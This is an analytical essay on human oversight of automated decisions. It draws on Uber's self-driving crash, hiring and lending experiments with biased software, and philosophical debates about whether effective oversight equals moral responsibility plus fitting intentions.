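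Giving people more to do is a less certain remedy. The simulator results suggest that manual driving holds attention better than supervising does. One theory, described in *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, is that too little work leaves people under-aroused. But the extra work has to direct attention to the right place. Uber's single operator also had to log unusual events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road.

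Uber's other changes were more direct. It went back to two people per car and installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The camera would very likely have caught Vasquez's longer glances. The NTSB said only that these measures begin to address the problem, and it had no figures on how well they work. A camera can also detect where someone is looking more easily than whether they are thinking about the road.

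Gaube and colleagues accept that some oversight may not be humanly possible. When a person has two seconds to respond to something that almost never happens, automatic braking is a better safeguard than a more diligent operator. Uber kept Volvo's automatic braking switched on when it resumed testing in December 2018. An operator still has to deal with emergencies the brakes can't handle, and staying alert for these will be even harder because they are rarer.

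## Does the overseer want what the role requires?

An alert reviewer who can override a score may know it is unfair and still leave it alone because she doesn't want to correct it. Sterz and colleagues therefore include fitting intentions among their conditions. They require an overseer to intend *pro tanto* to reduce risk. Philosophers use *pro tanto* for something that counts in favour of an action but can be outweighed. Suppose the reviewer could check a suspicious score only by opening the applicant's medical records, which she has no right to see. She can leave them closed and still have fitting intentions, because the applicant's privacy is a legitimate interest, unlike getting home ten minutes earlier.

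The definition mentions intentions but not motives. A reviewer who corrects unfair scores only because the university pays her a bonus seems to meet it, at least while the bonus rewards the right corrections. An employer can therefore use incentives to influence overseers' intentions without improving their character.

### Malice, indifference, divided loyalty and bias

Imagine four reviewers who all leave the same unfairly low score in place:

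- Greta dislikes people of the applicant's nationality and wants to keep her out.
- Hugo can see that the score is wrong but can't be bothered to correct it.
- Ines would like to correct it, but she also has to keep the university's average test results high, and this applicant would lower them.
- Jonas wants to be fair and believes the score is fair, because he expects less of people with foreign names without realising it.

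Training in how the software goes wrong might only teach Greta to do damage more efficiently, so the university should take away her override. Hugo needs a reason to make the effort, Ines needs different duties, and Jonas needs to find out about his habit. In a research project on AI and discrimination, the European Commission similarly distinguished "hard" interventions that restrict badly intentioned use from "soft" ones that help people who mean well.

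Good software may partly explain Hugo's indifference. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, describe a study by Dell'Acqua of recruiters who worked with AI of varying quality. The more experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was better, which Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel."

### An experiment on hiring and lending

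The Commission's project produced a large experiment on how people's own preferences affect their use of AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues presented it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024) and gave more detail in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. As would-be employees, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. As would-be borrowers, they received a loan of 100 units, which an investment turned into 300, and decided how much to pay back.

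The researchers then trained software to predict who would be among the top 30% at each task. The "generic" version used each applicant's age, education, income, gender and nationality, along with an "interview" score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. It strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals from the two countries chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 had no software, 474 saw grades from the fair version and 477 saw grades from the generic version. The researchers told people which version they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid each participant according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done at the sums, or how much that applicant had repaid.

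Before choosing, the professionals described their preferred applicants. Only 17% called gender irrelevant, and only 10% called nationality irrelevant. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. These are the main results, with estimates for applicants who were otherwise alike:

| Software | Woman against man | Italian against German |
|---|---|---|
| None | Participants chose the woman 54.2% of the time | Participants chose the Italian 46.8% to 47.6% of the time, depending on the statistical model |
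| Fair | No clear preference | Little change |
| Generic | Preference for men, mainly among male participants | Stronger preference for Germans |

Without software, the preference for women was statistically significant, but the preference for Germans was significant in only two of four models. Gaudeul and colleagues show the effects for the groups with software on a chart but give no figures.

They also describe the effect on gender inconsistently. They write in the full report's summary that the generic software introduced a bias against women, but in the results section that both versions reduced discrimination against men. A breakdown by participants' gender partly explains this, as male participants favoured women when they chose alone and men when they used the generic software.

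Participants who had said they preferred Italians chose more Italians, and this effect was about as large with the fair software as with the generic software or no software. So the fair software didn't stop people from acting on their preferences. It also didn't help them discriminate more precisely, which the researchers had considered possible.

### Following advice 55% of the time

Participants chose the applicant the software graded higher only about 55% of the time, even when the two applicants' grades were two steps apart. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as participants following the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased.

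That sounds like moderate reliance, but each choice had only two options, so someone who tossed a coin would have followed the advice 50% of the time. Suppose people followed the software in a share *q* of their choices and tossed a coin in the rest. Then:

q + (1 − q) ÷ 2 = 0.55

This makes *q* equal to 0.10, so the advice would have settled only one choice in ten.

Other explanations fit the same figure. People might have ignored the grades and agreed with the software slightly more often than not because their decisions and its grades both favored applicants with more education and income. The researchers have some evidence against this, since a better grade raised an applicant's chances even after they accounted for the applicant's characteristics. The average could also be the result of a few participants following the software every time while the others never looked at it.

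*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's own summary, treats the equal rates for the fair and generic software as a sign that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination. But the rates were equal partly because people hardly followed either version. In their 2024 paper, the researchers describe the participants as averse to algorithms rather than too ready to follow them.

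Many participants may have chosen almost at random. Hiring professionals without software picked people who had solved 59 sums on average, slightly below the average of 61 for all applicants. If those with the generic software had always followed it, their picks would have averaged 65. That figure probably overstates the software's advantage, because the researchers had trained it on the same applicants.

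TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes another hiring experiment, in which people relied on AI far more. Without AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. Even people who thought the AI was poor shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions. The 55% figure therefore does not apply to overseers in general.

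### What the experiment leaves open

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by the generic software. To know how much the people helped, though, we would have to compare their choices with what the software would have chosen on its own. Suppose the software, left alone, would pick the man in 75% of pairs with one man and one woman. People who follow its advice 55% of the time, whichever applicant it favours, would pick the man in this share of pairs:

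0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.525

They would have cut the software's preference for men from 25 percentage points above an even split to 2.5. The starting figure of 75% is invented, but the example shows that people can remove most of a bias and still leave some. They would also have discarded most of the software's useful information, and good intentions would not have caused either result.

The participants were not really overseers either. They made every decision themselves, which makes them gates in Baum and Laux's terms, and the researchers paid them for choosing productive applicants, not for preventing discrimination. Someone whose job was to look for unfair grades might have behaved differently. The experiment is better evidence of what people do when nobody has given them that job, as is the case for many managers who use hiring software.

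### Is unconscious bias a failure of intention?

Some of the bias in the experiment may have been unconscious. Even after Gaudeul and colleagues accounted for stated preferences, participants were 3.8 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country. The researchers take this as a sign of unconscious bias, although some participants may have been unwilling to admit a preference.

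Jonas expects less of people with foreign names, but he intends to be fair. By the wording of the definition, his intentions fit the role and he lacks epistemic access, because he doesn't know that the score is wrong or that his own judgement is skewed. If so, information should help him, and some evidence supports this. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a study in which only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes relied less on a gender-biased AI. In a University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when people first took a test designed to detect subconscious bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The test may also have alerted them to what the researchers were studying.

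If the university shows Jonas that he accepts low scores for applicants with foreign names twice as often as his colleagues do, and he carries on as before, he has become indifferent. So it seems best to treat unconscious bias as a lack of knowledge until the overseer has had a fair chance to learn about it.

Asking Jonas about his decisions probably won't reveal much. In the Commission's experiment, people who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. The EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, which doesn't depend on self-knowledge.

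### Overrides in real jobs

Evidence from real jobs suggests that human preferences can cancel out the effect of fair software. Kaya and Bogers cite a study in which people assessed AI-produced lists of candidates with a balance of men and women. The lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but not in others where people had strong preferences. They also cite research on a recruitment platform where recruiters sent people from immigrant and minority backgrounds 4% to 19% fewer messages than other citizens.

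Public officials can be selective too. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, whom Gaudeul and colleagues cite, found that police officers tended to follow AI advice when it matched their professional intuition. An experienced officer's intuition may be right, so this isn't necessarily prejudice. The Swedish caseworkers' overrides don't show ill will either, since some caseworkers were probably pursuing aims other than employment.

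Kaya and Bogers found a more encouraging pattern at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. They analysed 58,765 jobs for which recruiters had contacted about 1.35 million candidates between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, the recruiter could look at a list of AI-recommended candidates before searching the database, or search without it. Kaya and Bogers counted a result as fair if qualified men and women had the same chance of selection.

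Recruiters who searched without the AI produced fairer lists of candidates than the AI did. Recruiters who looked at the AI's recommendations first and then searched for more candidates produced the fairest lists. Supporters of oversight hope for this kind of improvement. But recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on the job's difficulty and industry, so differences between the jobs may explain some of the result.

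The result is also weak evidence about the recruiters' intentions. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs, dates of birth and gender in its search results, so a recruiter who wanted to favour men would have had trouble doing it.

In field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs, by contrast, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that showing evaluators the applicants' AI scores stopped them from giving women worse assessments than men. They calculate that the AI would have to be substantially biased against women before using it led to less gender diversity than human evaluation alone.

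These findings are compatible because overriding the software makes results fairer or less fair depending on whether the person is less or more biased than the software. An employer can't know which is the case without measuring the bias of both.

### Working for two masters

Ines may have good intentions, but her two jobs conflict. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to prevent unfairness in hiring and also invite only the best candidates to interview. If the manager can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people who look less suitable on paper, they can't do both. Baum and Laux advise treating such double roles as a design problem, which makes sense here because replacing Ines would leave her successor with the same conflict.

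Gaudeul and colleagues found divided loyalty when they interviewed 13 volunteers from their experiment, who repeated part of the task while thinking aloud. The volunteers distinguished their own biases from those of their employer and of society, but generally put the company's interests above their own view of fairness. One banker asked whose perspective to take and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some volunteers said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it matched the company's strategy.

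We can't tell from thirteen volunteers how common this attitude is, but it is easy to understand. Most of them didn't know whether their company had any organised way to prevent discrimination by AI, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override. People may also feel blameless when they follow a system. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh in which people did not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm, perhaps because they felt that whoever had told them to use it was responsible.

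A university could reduce the conflict by giving the oversight job to someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the average test results. That person would know less about daily admissions work, so the university would trade some epistemic access for better intentions.

### Care or silence

Having to explain her decisions can make a reviewer careful or discourage her from objecting, depending partly on which decisions she has to explain. She has a reason to examine every file if she might be asked about any decision, but if she has to explain only her overrides, her safest course is to leave doubtful scores alone.

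Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that employers document and monitor overrides and require people to explain them, because some people override to suit their own prejudices. This might catch Greta, but it could also deter a conscientious reviewer from overriding when she has a sound suspicion but little proof.

Suppose the reviewer makes 1,000 decisions, including 50 overrides, and a supervisor has time to question 50 of the decisions. If the supervisor questions every override, the reviewer can avoid all questions by never overriding. If the supervisor instead picks 5% of all decisions at random, an override is no more likely to be questioned than an acceptance. The sample would contain about 2 or 3 overrides and 47 or 48 acceptances.

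But two or three overrides are too few to reveal a prejudice. A university could have someone study the pattern of all the reviewer's overrides without asking her to write a report on each. She would have to explain herself only if the pattern looked wrong, or if one of her decisions came up in the random sample.

### Making the job worth doing

Hugo might try harder in a better-designed job. Sterz and colleagues draw on work psychology, which links motivation to varied skills, a complete and significant task, autonomy, and feedback. They warn that badly designed work can lead people to stop trying, or to override outputs just to feel needed.

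*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops meant to find out what would make oversight more satisfying. Four groups of three people from psychology and computer science each met for two two-hour sessions. In the first, participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 student answers, using a printed sample solution. This gave them less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed what had helped and hindered them. In the second session, they built paper models of the screen they would have liked.

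Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about three other approaches: looking for undeserved points where the AI seemed weak, making sure that borderline students got a fair grade, and concentrating on answers that were easy and enjoyable to check. The researchers drew four needs from the discussions:

- to understand their role, responsibilities and tasks
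- to see what the AI could do and how it reached its decisions
- to contribute something meaningful
- to exchange views with other overseers and with the AI.

The researchers combined these needs with a model of good work called SMART, which stands for stimulation, mastery, agency, relatedness and tolerable demands. From this they drew up twelve considerations for designing oversight screens. For example, a screen that shows where the AI tends to go wrong could help overseers master the job, and one that lets them compare notes with colleagues could make the job less lonely.

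These are reasonable suggestions, but the workshops didn't test whether they make anyone a better overseer. More enjoyable work isn't always more useful, because a grader who concentrates on the answers that are pleasant to check may miss the ones where the AI did the most harm. An employer should look for changes that make the work both more enjoyable and more useful, such as telling a reviewer what happened to the applicants whose scores she corrected. The professionals in the Commission's interviews asked for that kind of feedback.

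### Who decides which intentions fit?

If the employer alone defined the overseer's role, a racist overseer at a university that wanted to exclude people of colour would count as having fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues avoid this by making risk reduction part of the role, whatever the employer wants. But someone still has to decide how much weight other interests deserve.

The law is an obvious candidate for a standard of what an overseer should want. EU law forbids discrimination, so a bank can't make discrimination a fitting aim for its overseers by writing it into a strategy. But laws are general, and people can disagree about whether a particular result is fair. Professional duties can fill some of the gaps. A doctor who oversees diagnostic software has duties to patients that a hospital manager can't cancel, though an admissions reviewer may have no comparable code.

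The affected people have the most at stake, but they also have interests of their own. Every applicant would like a higher score, and a university can't give one to everybody. Affected people are better placed to help choose the standard than to judge individual cases. Kaya and Bogers did something like this when they based their measure of fairness on earlier interviews with job seekers, recruiters and company representatives.

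It seems sensible for the law to set limits that no employer can change, and for the employer to settle the rest with the profession and the people affected before the overseer starts work. Otherwise Ines has to decide alone, during a busy season, how much an applicant's fair treatment is worth to the university.

### Designing for an overseer nobody has to trust

Johann Laux, who wrote the taxonomy of gates and switches with Baum, has separately proposed "institutionalised distrust", which means designing institutions that don't depend on trusting the overseer. Democracies similarly make even honest politicians face elections, courts and the press.

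Several measures in this section would suit such an institution. Hiding names and photographs, as Jobindex does, makes it harder to act on a prejudice, conscious or not. A second reviewer can look at a sample of decisions, and a statistician can compare results across groups. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuously and rigorously assessing whether human control works, because ineffective oversight could leave the affected people worse off.

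These checks take time to work. Suppose a reviewer lowers 40 scores in a season, 26 for women and 14 for men, although the two groups are equal in size and quality. An unbiased reviewer would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, so in an office of 50 unbiased reviewers, about four would look suspicious. If the same pattern continued over 400 lowered scores, chance could hardly explain it, but by then many women would have received unfairly low scores.

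Somebody also has to want to carry out the checks, unlike the Uber supervisors who rarely watched the recordings of their operators. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly warn that oversight by institutions can fail if the organisation's own unwritten rules are biased. Spreading the checks among people with different interests helps, though at least one of them still has to care about the result. A dean, an outside auditor and a student representative, for example, are unlikely to have the same reasons for ignoring a problem.

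Institutionalised distrust can do more about Greta than about Hugo. It can limit her access and eventually expose her pattern of overrides. It can also push Hugo to correct the kinds of fault that an auditor knows to look for. But if nobody has yet noticed that the software mishandles schools without grades, no audit will catch Hugo's failure to investigate. The university then has to rely on a reviewer curious enough to ask why those scores are so low.

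## Is an effective overseer simply a morally responsible one with fitting intentions?

A reviewer who knows that a score is unfair, could correct it and chooses not to is responsible for the result, but nobody would call her an effective overseer. According to Sterz and colleagues, fitting intentions are all she lacks:

Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions

If this is right, and a reviewer wasn't responsible for preventing an unfair rejection, the university can't claim that she was overseeing the software effectively.

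### How the formula follows

For a given overseer and risk, *C* stands for causal power, *K* for epistemic access, *S* for self-control and *F* for fitting intentions. *E* means that the overseer is effective, and *R* means that they are morally responsible.

1. *E* if and only if *C*, *K*, *S* and *F* (the definition of effectiveness).
2. *R* if and only if *C*, *K* and *S* (the definition of moral responsibility).
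3. Therefore, *E* if and only if *R* and *F*.

Line 3 replaces "*C*, *K* and *S*" in line 1 with *R*. If each letter means the same thing in both definitions, anyone who accepts lines 1 and 2 has to accept line 3. The open question is whether line 2 is a good account of moral responsibility.

Sterz and colleagues adapted line 2 from an existing definition of moral responsibility in computing. They also drew on more general philosophy, including Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. In their view, most accounts of moral responsibility involve causal connection, knowledge and autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) covers the same ideas with two conditions. People are open to praise or blame for an action if they had enough control over it and were sufficiently aware of what they were doing.

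Line 2 is broader than this, because it covers anything a person has the power to affect, even if they haven't acted yet. That suits overseers, who mostly fail by not acting. But it also covers a cleaner who sees an unfair score on an unlocked screen and knows how the override works. The cleaner has power, knowledge and self-control, so under line 2 they are as responsible for the score as the reviewer is. This example doesn't refute the formula, which applies only to overseers. Still, line 2 seems to omit whether dealing with the problem is your job, which matters to responsibility.

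### The overseer who skipped the training

In September, a university holds a training session to explain that its admissions software treats missing grades as bad grades. Karim, a reviewer, skips it because he expects to be bored. In February, he sees a very low score for an applicant whose school doesn't give grades. He wants to be fair, but he doesn't know the score is wrong, so he leaves it alone.

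Karim lacks epistemic access, so he isn't an effective overseer. Line 2 implies that he isn't responsible for the score either, yet most people would blame him for it. If they are right, he is both responsible and well-intentioned, and the formula wrongly implies that he is effective.

Philosophers call this culpable ignorance. Ignorance normally excuses people, but most philosophers think it doesn't fully excuse those who are to blame for it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a man at a fitness centre presses what he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that a woman is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. He might have known what the switch did if he hadn't thrown away the instruction booklet without reading it. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an act like throwing away the booklet a "benighting act", because it leaves the person unaware that what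 they do later is wrong.

The usual reply is to trace the blame back to the earlier choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls this responsibility derivative. The person did not meet every condition for responsibility at the time of the harm, but did at some suitable earlier time. Karim knew in September that he ought to attend and could easily have done so.

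Tracing explains why we blame Karim, but the formula then has to specify a time and an object. It could be reworded like this: at a given time, an overseer is effective with regard to a given risk if and only if they are then *directly* responsible for reducing that risk and have fitting intentions. Karim's case now looks like this:

| Time | Object | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Directly responsible |
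|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Learning how the software fails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| February | The unfair score | Yes | No | Yes | No |

As the formula requires, Karim is neither directly responsible for the score nor effective in February. We can still blame him because of what he did in September. Sterz and colleagues allow for different objects and for past events, but they don't distinguish direct from derivative responsibility.

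Tracing doesn't always work. The philosopher Manuel Vargas objects that people often knew too little at the earlier time too. Timpe, in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, replies that this problem is much less serious once we look more closely at what people need to know. But suppose Karim thought the session was about choosing passwords. We might then blame him for not reading the invitation, but we would have to ask whether he knew that the invitation mattered. Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, conclude that blame must trace back to a choice the person knew was wrong. Such choices may be rare, and if they are, many people we ordinarily blame are blameless.

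Others reject that conclusion. Wieland's *Ethics of ignorance* (2020) contrasts two views. Volitionists would blame Karim only if he was aware that he had to inform himself better. Attributionists would blame him if he stayed ignorant because he didn't care enough about the applicants. Rudy argues in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* that volitionists have too narrow an idea of control, and bases culpability on people's capacities instead. Roughly, Karim would be to blame if he was capable of realising that the session mattered.

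Views that base responsibility on a person's capacities are a bigger problem for the formula. Perhaps Karim could have worked out in February, from the blank where the grades should be, that something was wrong. Some philosophers would hold him directly responsible at that moment, even though the thought never occurred to him. He would then be directly responsible and well-intentioned but ineffective, and specifying when he is responsible, and for what, wouldn't help. Sterz and colleagues could insist that direct responsibility requires actual knowledge, but they would be taking one side of an unsettled debate.

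The university doesn't have to settle who is to blame in February, because the applicant would have been safer either way if nobody could start reviewing scores without completing the training.

### The dead stop button

Lena oversees a factory robot. One day its arm swings towards a colleague she dislikes. She believes the red button would stop the robot, but she decides to let it hit him, and it breaks his wrist. A wire behind the button came loose overnight, so pressing it would have done nothing, but Lena doesn't know this.

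This is a variation on a famous kind of case by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist stands ready to make someone perform an act if that person shows any sign of not doing it. The person does it for their own reasons, so the neuroscientist never interferes. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, holds that the person is responsible for the act, even though it would have happened regardless.

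Lena was not an effective overseer, since the dead button was a pseudo-option. By line 2, she wasn't responsible for the broken wrist either, because she had no power to prevent it. If that seems too lenient, a defender of the formula can again be more specific about what she is responsible for. Lena is responsible for deciding not to press the button, but not for the broken wrist, which would have happened whatever she decided. Similarly, Fischer and Ravizza discuss a man who decides not to save a drowning child, unaware that sharks would have stopped him. They hold him responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to do so.

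A different version of the case poses a bigger problem. Suppose the button works, but Lena has an undiagnosed condition that would have paralysed her arm if she had started to reach for it. She never reaches for the button, because she wants her colleague to get hurt.

| | Dead button | Arm would have frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Lena could have pressed the button | Yes | No |
| Lena could have stopped the robot | No | No |
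| She stayed still for her own reasons | Yes | Yes |
| She could have taken any path of action | Yes | No |
| She was an effective overseer | No | No |

Sterz and colleagues define self-control to cover "any path of action", so Lena lacks it in the frozen-arm case, where she couldn't follow through on a decision to press the button. But the guidance control in their footnote doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza contrast it with regulative control, the power to do either of two things. Lena had guidance control over staying still because she stayed still for her own reasons, through her own normal way of responding to reasons.

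The definition is better than the footnote for effectiveness, because her colleague needed someone who could press the button. Guidance control may be enough for responsibility, but if *S* means one thing in line 1 and another in line 2, line 3 does not follow. Sterz and colleagues could keep the formula by dropping the footnote, but they would have to accept that responsibility requires real alternatives, which many philosophers deny.

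The philosopher Neil Levy takes a middle position, that people may not need real alternatives to be blameworthy but must believe they have some. Lena believed she could stop the robot, so Levy could blame her. Carolina Sartorio goes further and argues that someone can be blameworthy even if they know they couldn't have done otherwise, as long as knowing this didn't affect how they decided. On both views, Lena's blame depends on her thinking and not on the wiring or her arm, which determined whether her colleague was safe.

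### Knowing enough to be blamed and knowing enough to help

The formula also requires *K* to mean the same in both definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four things people may have to be aware of before we can blame them: what they are doing, its moral significance, its possible consequences and the alternatives. An overseer has to know much the same things, but someone can meet one knowledge requirement without meeting the other.

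A reviewer may have attended the training but not think of it when the low score appears. Many philosophers think knowledge at the back of someone's mind is enough for blame. For example, a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy. But a rule doesn't help the applicant if the reviewer doesn't remember it in time.

A true belief can also be enough for blame when it isn't knowledge. In an example by Gideon Rosen, Dorfman wants to poison his wife and buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. He has no good reason to trust the chemist, but this time the arsenic is real and she dies. Dorfman's belief that he had bought arsenic was true only by luck, but he seems no less to blame. An overseer who relied on such luck would sometimes prevent harm, but not reliably.

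An overseer can also know enough to help without knowing enough to be morally responsible. A reviewer might send every file without grades to a colleague because a checklist requires it, and never learn why. She would prevent many unfair rejections. But she may not know that anything unfair is happening, and some philosophers would then deny that she deserves praise for preventing it.

We usually hold someone responsible for a particular event, but judge an overseer's effectiveness over many. The reviewer in the earlier calculation recognised 35 of 50 harmful outputs. If she could act on all 35, she is responsible under line 2 for those but not for the other 15. That doesn't tell us whether recognising 35 out of 50 is enough to make her effective.

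The formula therefore holds for responsibility as Sterz and colleagues define it, provided we fix the time and the object and give each condition a single meaning. It doesn't hold for every kind of responsibility that philosophers, courts or newspapers discuss. Even if the public rightly blames a reviewer for an unfair rejection, she may never have been in a position to prevent it.

### What the drone operators felt

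How responsible people feel is a separate question. In the drone experiment described earlier, Faas and colleagues also examined whether people feel less responsible for a crash when software leaves them fewer of the six actions to choose from.

Each situation began with a 40-second video from the drone, with an alarm sounding after 30 seconds. When the video ended, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action. After the unavoidable crash in the tenth situation, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

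People who could select only one action felt less responsible than the others. Having two, four or six actions to choose from made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. Cutting the choices from six to two also had no detectable effect on accuracy, but cutting them to one improved it.

People with one selectable action also felt they had known less and had contributed less to the crash. The groups did not differ in how responsible they held the system's developer. The paper is inconsistent about how responsible they held the AI itself. The abstract reports no difference, but the results include a significant one between the one-action and six-action groups.

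Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. But none of the 274 people could have prevented the crash they rated, so none had a meaningful choice and, by the definition in line 2, none was responsible for it. People with two useless options still felt more responsible than people with one. They may have been responding to the appearance of a choice, or remembering the nine earlier situations in which their choices had mattered.

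Designers could use this to mislead overseers, for example by adding a second button that does nothing useful just to make them feel responsible. Faas and colleagues warn about this temptation. The participants were not trained overseers, and no real drone crashed, so people in a real control room might feel differently.

### Moral crumple zones

The public can also hold overseers responsible for things they could hardly have prevented. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares these overseers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, because the nearest human operator takes the blame when the whole system fails.

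One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that managers had ignored repeated problems with the clogged filters that started the sequence.

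Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. A pilot raised the nose of the plane when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, the warning started again. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

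Line 2 offers a way to check whether such blame is fair. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked epistemic access because of how others had designed the control room, so by this definition they weren't responsible for misjudging the water level. The pilots are a harder case because Elish thinks they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall, but also that years of automated flying had left them poorly prepared to do it.

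Elish distinguishes a moral crumple zone from an ordinary scapegoat because the structure of a system can create a crumple zone without anyone intending it. For example, regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. A university could do the same to a reviewer by giving her fifteen seconds per file while its written procedures make her responsible for every final score.

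Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, which a *New York Times* headline attributed to a computer mistake. The technicians' only sign of the fault was patients' reports of pain. The public also learned of the accidents only after months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

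Elish writes about how people perceive blame, not who is legally liable. An operator can be at fault and still be a moral crumple zone. The safety driver in the Tempe crash was at fault, but she could also absorb blame that belonged to Uber.

### When nobody seems responsible

The opposite problem is a responsibility gap, where AI causes harm but nobody had enough control or foresight to be morally responsible for it. Line 2 can produce such a gap if the software company tested its product carefully, the university had no warning, and the reviewer had no means of noticing the fault. None of them would then have known enough to be responsible. Elish suggests that human operators are often blamed when such gaps arise.

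One response is to require that people have meaningful human control over a system before anyone uses it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for this in 2018, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
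- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to be morally responsible for it.

A system can respond to some of a person's reasons but not others. A self-driving car might brake, merge and give way correctly without responding to its driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Admissions software might respond to every grade and test result it receives, but not to the university's commitment to treat schools that don't give grades fairly.

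Tracing in this sense means having the right person in place before anything goes wrong, which is different from tracing Karim's blame back to September. That person could be an engineer who never sees an application, so software could meet both conditions without an effective overseer. An overseer can also be effective when the software tracks the university's reasons badly, which may be when one is needed most.

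Meaningful human control also doesn't guarantee that someone is responsible for a harm, because a suitably placed engineer can still fail to foresee it. Baum and colleagues instead see the main task as closing a control gap, which means building systems whose risks are morally acceptable, whether or not anyone is to blame when they fail.

### Owing an answer without being at fault

Kiener offers a different way to close the gap. A person is morally answerable for something if others can reasonably ask them to explain and justify their part in it. In Kiener's account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harms of that type. The obligation often comes with a role, as it does for drivers and surgeons. Kiener calls this *strict* moral answerability because it doesn't require fault, bad intentions or even the ability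 to foresee the particular harm.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver takes every reasonable care but, through bad luck, runs over a child. It would be callous of him to tell the parents that the accident has nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to an answer from him, even if it is only that he did his best and the accident was beyond his control.

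The argument draws on John Gardner, who held that a reason doesn't disappear when we fail to do what it favours. A father who can't take his children to the beach today as he promised still has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, the lorry driver had a reason to protect pedestrians from harm, and once he has failed, answering to the child's parents is part of the next best thing he can do. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as conclusive proof.

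The philosopher David Shoemaker would say that the driver isn't answerable. He thinks answerability requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what one is doing, and the driver had none if the accident was unforeseeable. As Baum and colleagues explain, Kiener replies in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) that the driver had an earlier opportunity, when he could take precautions against accidents in general, such as checking his brakes, and that in taking them he was already responding to the reasons against hitting anyone.

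This explains well why the driver shouldn't just walk away, but it is less clear that what he owes is a form of *responsibility*. Someone could accept that he should speak to the parents out of decency and still say that nobody was responsible for the death. Kiener responds by asking what would still be missing once everyone involved had answered. If the answers reveal a fault, blame may follow, and if they don't, Kiener sees no need for it. An injured person might reply that they also need compensation. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question, which answerability makes easier to deal with but doesn't settle.

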